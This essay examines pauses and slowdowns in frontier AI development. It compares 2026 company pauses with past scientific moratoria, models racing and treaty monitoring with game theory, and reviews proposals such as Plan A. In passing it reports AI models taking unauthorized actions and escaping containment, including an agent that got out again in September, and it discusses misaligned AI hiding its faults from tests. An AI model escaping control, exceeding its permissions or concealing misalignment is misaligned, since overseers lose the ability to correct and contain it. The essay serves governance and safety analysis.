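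After these incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own hacking tests. It also halted its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) compared these pauses with similar steps at OpenAI. During the pause, Anthropic built software that blocks an attempted escape before the model can carry it out, and moved risky tests into stronger isolation. It asked its outside testers to check that their environments were sealed and to state clearly what was off limits. Most of the work had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring software.

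Anthropic began a longer delay in the autumn. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had postponed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) against theft and to improve the model's alignment. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, no incident prompted the decision.

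Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and is moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, and the company will extend the delay in pretraining its next model if the improvements fall short. This is roughly a small version of Gan's policy of learning first, with at least six weeks instead of a year, and its results are not yet known.

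### The cases compared

| Case | Length | Task, and who did it | Condition for ending | Were rivals bound? | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the guidelines | Sort experiments by risk and write safety rules; biologists and the NIH | Agreed precautions | Mostly, by consent | Yes, in revised form |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | 38 months | Assess the risks and create a review process; advisers, consultants and officials | A new review policy | No, US federal funding only | Weakly; few reviews and a new suspension in 2025 |
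| February 2020 | 41 days from alarm to pandemic | Prepare and contain the virus; few governments took it on in time | None | Nothing held the virus back | Yes, where people did the work |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About a month | Repair training environments; the staff who built them | A new review of each flagged environment | No | Partly; reviewers still let some flaws through |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 2 weeks for some training, 39 days for the largest run | Seal and monitor research systems; OpenAI staff | New requirements, judged by OpenAI | No | Partly; an agent got out again in September |
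| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Secure tests and training; Anthropic staff and partners | New safeguards, judged by Anthropic | No | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Find and close escape routes; staff and AI agents | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards | No | Too early to tell |

The length of a pause is a poor guide to how well people used it. OpenAI found and fixed many flaws in 11 days, while much of the gain-of-function pause passed after the experts had reported. A condition for ending a pause helps most when the people who want to resume can meet it themselves. Virologists wanted most to restart the gain-of-function work, but they could only wait for officials to write a policy.

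Only the recombinant DNA moratorium came close to binding rivals, and it was in a field with little commercial competition. Days before OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI later acknowledged that its September pause had hurt it competitively.

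The companies also gave up very little time. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks and 27% in six weeks. The August halt covered only part of OpenAI's training, so it probably delayed the company's progress by less than its full length. These pauses were long enough for engineers to repair systems they already understood, but they are weak evidence about what alignment researchers would do with a year or two. In all the cases, people wrote rules, built tests, repaired software and bred safer bacteria, but none produced a solution to a deep scientific problem. Supporters of caps hope for some of the same work, but also for discoveries that nobody knows how to produce on a schedule.

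The time bought by a cap could also be harder to use than the time in the company pauses, because a cap doesn't itself free anyone for safety work. Anthropic had 150 engineers to spare when it stopped most product development. Under a cap, capability research continues below the limit, so a company's best staff stay busy with it unless managers move them.

In some respects, the rules that remained after the pauses resemble a rate cap more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors, although this varies widely between jobs. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83% of the computing for the models themselves, so their work takes 20% longer. In return for this small, lasting slowdown, the models' actions are monitored, at least by software. OpenAI could make up for the slowdown by buying more chips, which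 a strict cap would not allow.

Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, it will not use the model in research to make later models more capable, but staff can use it for safety and security work if the company has judged it safe to use internally. If such a model arrived every four months, the wait would delay each successor by at most about a tenth of that interval. This is a weak speed limit, but unlike a cap in FLOP/s, it sets aside time specifically for safety and security work.

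### The bias in remembered cases

People remember Asilomar because it went well and February 2020 because it went badly, but they tend to forget pauses that ended quietly, with or without useful work. Few arguments about AI mention the pause that began in January 2012, when influenza researchers agreed to stop some of their own gain-of-function experiments for 60 days and did not resume for about a year. These cases can show what makes a pause useful, but not how often pauses are useful. To find out how often, someone would have to list all the pauses in a field before looking at how they turned out.

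The bias is stronger with AI companies because outsiders depend on what the companies disclose. Anthropic described its April freeze at the end of August, in a post about the summer's incidents, and OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. Companies have reason to publicise pauses in which they fixed something and keep quiet about those that achieved little. They may also have kept some useful pauses quiet, since announcing a pause means admitting that something was wrong.

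## How competition uses up the time and rules meant to prevent it

An AI company that pauses alone can lose ground to its rivals, as OpenAI acknowledged after its September pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes this problem as a game in which two countries each choose whether to pause or advance. The same reasoning fits companies.

In the game, survival is worth 1 to each player and control of the technology is worth another 4. If both make the same choice, each expects half the control. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A player's payoffs are then:

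| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Player pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Player advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Each gets more by advancing, whatever the rival does, so both advance and get 1.0, although both would get more if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the numbers, which are invented. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were above 53%, rather than the assumed 40%, a player would do better to pause even while the rival advanced. Someone who expects a race to end in disaster therefore has a selfish reason to stop alone.

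A cap that applies to everyone adds a penalty for advancing. If the expected penalty (its size times the chance of getting caught) is above 0.7, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A regulator that caught half of all violations would need a penalty of 1.4, which is nearly half of what a player gains by advancing alone. Fines of up to 3% of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, would probably be too small. The power to switch off a cluster might be enough. A company also gives up less by complying with a cap than by pausing completely, since it can keep working below the limit, so a smaller penalty might do.

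### Where the race can move

Companies that can no longer compete on computing can still compete in other ways. Navies did something similar after 1922, when five powers signed a treaty in Washington that limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and the navies were soon competing to build cruisers of the largest permitted size. Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on a total for cruisers until 1930. Still, the treaty limited competition in battleships for more than a decade.

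Under a compute cap, companies will most likely compete by improving their algorithms. Suppose two companies both compute at the limit, and one improves its algorithms' efficiency sixfold a year while the other improves its own fivefold. After two years, the faster company gets 44% more out of the same computing. The cap stops the slower company from buying more chips to catch up, so it has more reason to put money and people into finding better algorithms.

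People disagree about how dangerous this would be. One commenter on a launch post by the AI Futures Project expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. Another thought this less likely, arguing that roughly 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would restrict research as well as the scale of training to prevent such advances.

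Under a limit on training, companies could also run existing models at full speed to stockpile training data for when the limit ends. The AI Futures Project warns of this and of companies paying an outside firm to generate data. If companies expect the cap to be lifted, they also have reason to stockpile chips, because whoever owns the most when that happens can move fastest. Competition for researchers would probably grow too, since companies could spend money on salaries that they can't spend on larger training runs. That could draw people away from safety work, which needs some of the same skills.

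A cap on computing therefore probably wouldn't end the race, but it should slow it, because growth in computing has driven much of past progress. The companies would still have little more reason than before to spend the added months on safety.

### What companies did when people asked them to slow down

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would check. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly.

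No leading developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI, in July. Google released its first Gemini models in December. The letter set out work to do during the six months, but no company could count on its rivals to stop.

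A pause in 2023 may also have given researchers less to do. Amodei now argues that models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Researchers could have written rules and tests, but they would have had few examples of the behaviour that now worries them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

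The game predicts this. A company with a long lead can use some of it for safety work, while a company in a close race loses by stopping. But if every company adopted the same condition, none would have to pause in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic did pause some work later in 2026, so the change did not end all restraint, but it made it harder for rivals to rely on Anthropic stopping.

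In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Asking for this, rather than asking their employers to stop, makes sense if they think no company can safely slow down alone. It also means that the first months of a slowdown would go into building the tools.

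### Amodei's "extra year or two"

Amodei joined the call on 12 September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, which might give them "an extra year or two" for alignment research and testing. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises the three steps he proposed. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked development. Finally, governments would extend the coordination to other countries, including authoritarian ones. Only Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators took effect without anyone else's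 agreement, and evaluators alone do not slow a company down.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed publicly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent auditors but also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster. These replies committed the companies to very little slowing. Outlook India notes that Musk's reply, "Dario is right", endorsed no particular policy, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Anthropic was itself preparing to sell shares to the public.

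Competition law was another obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back their products can break laws against cartels. Amodei therefore asked the government for waivers. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting. He is probably right about outside evaluators, since each company can let them in on its own, but an agreement on how fast to train new models looks much more like the conduct those laws forbid.

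Others rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". In the game's terms, he gives great weight to controlling the technology and little to the danger of racing. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global decisions. Some critics, including the investor David Sacks, doubted Amodei's motives.

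Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement. But such a delay lasts only as long as the company is willing to accept the drawbacks, and nothing stops its rivals from using the time to get ahead.

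By December, the companies had signed the voluntary White House accord and paused some training, but they had not agreed on a common pace. Amodei's second essay, dated 30 November, went further than his first by setting out five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

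In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, US companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. But the US could use up its lead during the negotiations and have none left if they failed.

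### How long two countries could keep a pause

A government can punish a company that breaks a cap, but nobody has similar authority over the United States or China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It expects China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms.

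Gan shows why catching up can take longer than the lead itself. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own, slower research. If that research runs at a steady speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is how much progress the follower gets from copying, compared with its own research, when the leader stops. With δ = 0.132 and u = 3.9, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Without any copying, it would need six.

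Two countries can pause for longer together than the leader can alone. In Gan's model, racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers this to 29%, provided safety research continues, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, but a joint pause could last 36 months and lower the chance to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%.

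Computing keeps growing during the pause while research stands still. If computing doubles every six months, a secret project launched late in the pause starts with far more of it than one launched early, so the other country has less time to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

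Gan then works out when an agreement stops being worth keeping:

1. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month. If the cheater needs w months to catch up, they find it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw).
2. A cheater who gets caught ends up in a race worth 1.0. One who succeeds gets 3.2. Honest cooperation is worth 2.5, so cheating doesn't pay if m × w is at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383.
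3. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and neither country will spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 × m, so m can be at most about 0.056.
4. Together, these limits require a catch-up time of at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
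| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so cooperation holds only until month 18.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and holds until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

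These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on assumed inputs. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The lead and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Different assumptions can change the results greatly. A follower with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring. If the danger of a full-speed takeoff is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation ends within days because avoiding the race is worth less. The standard of deterrence is also lower than most governments would accept, since a secret project still has a 68% chance of success at the minimum level of monitoring.

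Judging by the model, a cap on the total stock of chips matters more than a cap on the speed of each system. If neither country's computing grew, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking during the pause. A cap on speed alone would not have this effect, since both countries could keep adding clusters.

### Rules for how companies use the time

A week after the July letter, the AI Futures Project published several tentative rules for the United States that would require companies to do more during a slowdown than wait for it to end.

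One rule would require a company to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the company would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of its code. If it used the safety share to improve its models, its competitors would benefit too, without sharing the cost.

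The time could still go to waste. A company could fill its 25% with large, easy experiments that nobody needs. It might also keep its real production code out of the safety work to avoid publishing it, making the results less relevant. The group admits this problem and suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% for safety. Growth in computing would also weaken the rule. If a company used to spend half its computing on capability research and its total doubles every six months, the 5% it may still spend on that research will equal the old amount after 20 months.

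The group's alternative is its nine-month lag, under which companies may use only older models for AI research. Customers would then get a new model before the company used it to build the next one, giving the public time to find its faults. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage the research or shape its successor to share its goals. But it wouldn't require companies to do safety work. They could spend the nine months running more copies of the older model, or hiring people to do what the newer one would have done. If the rule exempted safety research, companies would have a reason to label capability research as safety. Auditors would have to judge what companies were using each model for.

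If governments had time to prepare it, the group would prefer a ceiling on risk. Several independent organisations would work inside each company and estimate the chance that the company causes an existential catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates and require the company to stay below, for example, 1% a month. A company could then move faster by making its models safer, which would give it a direct reason to use the time well. The group acknowledges that 1% is enormous by the standards of aviation, where US regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

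This rule depends on estimates that nobody yet knows how to make reliably. Companies might find it cheaper to persuade the assessors than to reduce the danger. Because the assessors look only a short way ahead, companies could also neglect research that takes years to produce results. A government could also use the assessors' judgement to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a simple limit on computing.

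Gan tested versions of all three rules in a model where a foreign rival keeps racing.

| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries' AI stays dangerous until each finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of computing for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
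| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Sets a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

On the first assumption, the lag on models and the risk ceiling are worse than racing. Both slow the leader most when its AI models are already very capable, which gives the rival time to catch up with equally dangerous ones. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly. But the model treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. The AI Futures Project hopes that China would regulate too, and points out that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy. US companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft, which might lengthen their lead.

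### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until about 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Each stage of the delay has its own purpose.

| Stage | What happens | What people do with the time |
|---|---|---|
| From 2029 | Both countries declare their chips and pause new training | Negotiate the rules and install monitoring equipment |
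| Early 2030s to 2035 | Training resumes under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise together | Publish research, let other companies and countries catch up, and adapt to job losses |
| 2035 to about 2040 | AI stays at the level of top human experts | Use these systems to work on alignment, and decide what values later ones should have |
| After about 2040 | AI advances beyond human level | Nothing further, if alignment is solved; otherwise the pause continues |

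Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explains the alignment work in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Researchers would first build systems in which separately trained AIs monitor one another, while other teams try to break the defences. They would then train expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs would do alignment research, aiming to develop systems whose safety people can understand or prove.

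Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short for this. A misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so quick tests would not reveal them. Researchers might also have to stop and start again several times as methods change. He doubts even ten years would be enough if only humans did the research. He thinks a few years might be enough with large numbers of trustworthy AI researchers.

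Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that waiting too long would have its own dangers. Its author, who contributed some writing to the scenario, worries most that the agreement would collapse, as several nuclear agreements have. The scenario also assumes that inspectors miss about 1.5% of existing chips, though the group behind it calculates that a country would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with those chips. Better chips and algorithms would also weaken the agreement over time, as they would any fixed cap.

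### What critics of Plan A say

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* focuses on the compute overhang that the delay would create. In the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway progress about five times as fast. Changes that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. A country could also gain a sudden advantage by using algorithms that researchers had published but the agreement had banned.

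Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. Chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending permission. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If one country cheated, the other would have to choose between racing and a response that would destroy both countries' data centres and probably much of their economies. Forethought suggests letting AI systems launch the strikes automatically, which would make the threat more believable but would also remove humans from the decision to bomb another country's property.

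Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of stopping chip production and letting capability rise slowly through better software. This is closer to a compute cap. It would leave less computing for a sudden race, and governments could add chips later if more computing proved safer, which would be much easier than destroying chips already built. But software leaks more easily to secret projects, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post favoured a similar plan and guessed that strict limits on the supply of computing could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The commenter gave no calculation for this estimate, which is much longer than the delays calculated earlier for a cap on training compute.

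Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspections cannot settle who keeps the lead or how countries share the gains. Plan A appeals to China because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington is likely to reject it for the same reason. If a deal preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Plan A would also make the two countries more equal, and Gan finds that agreements become harder to sustain as that happens.

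Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that many other critics expect that one or both governments would never agree. The people who wrote the scenario put the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it did.
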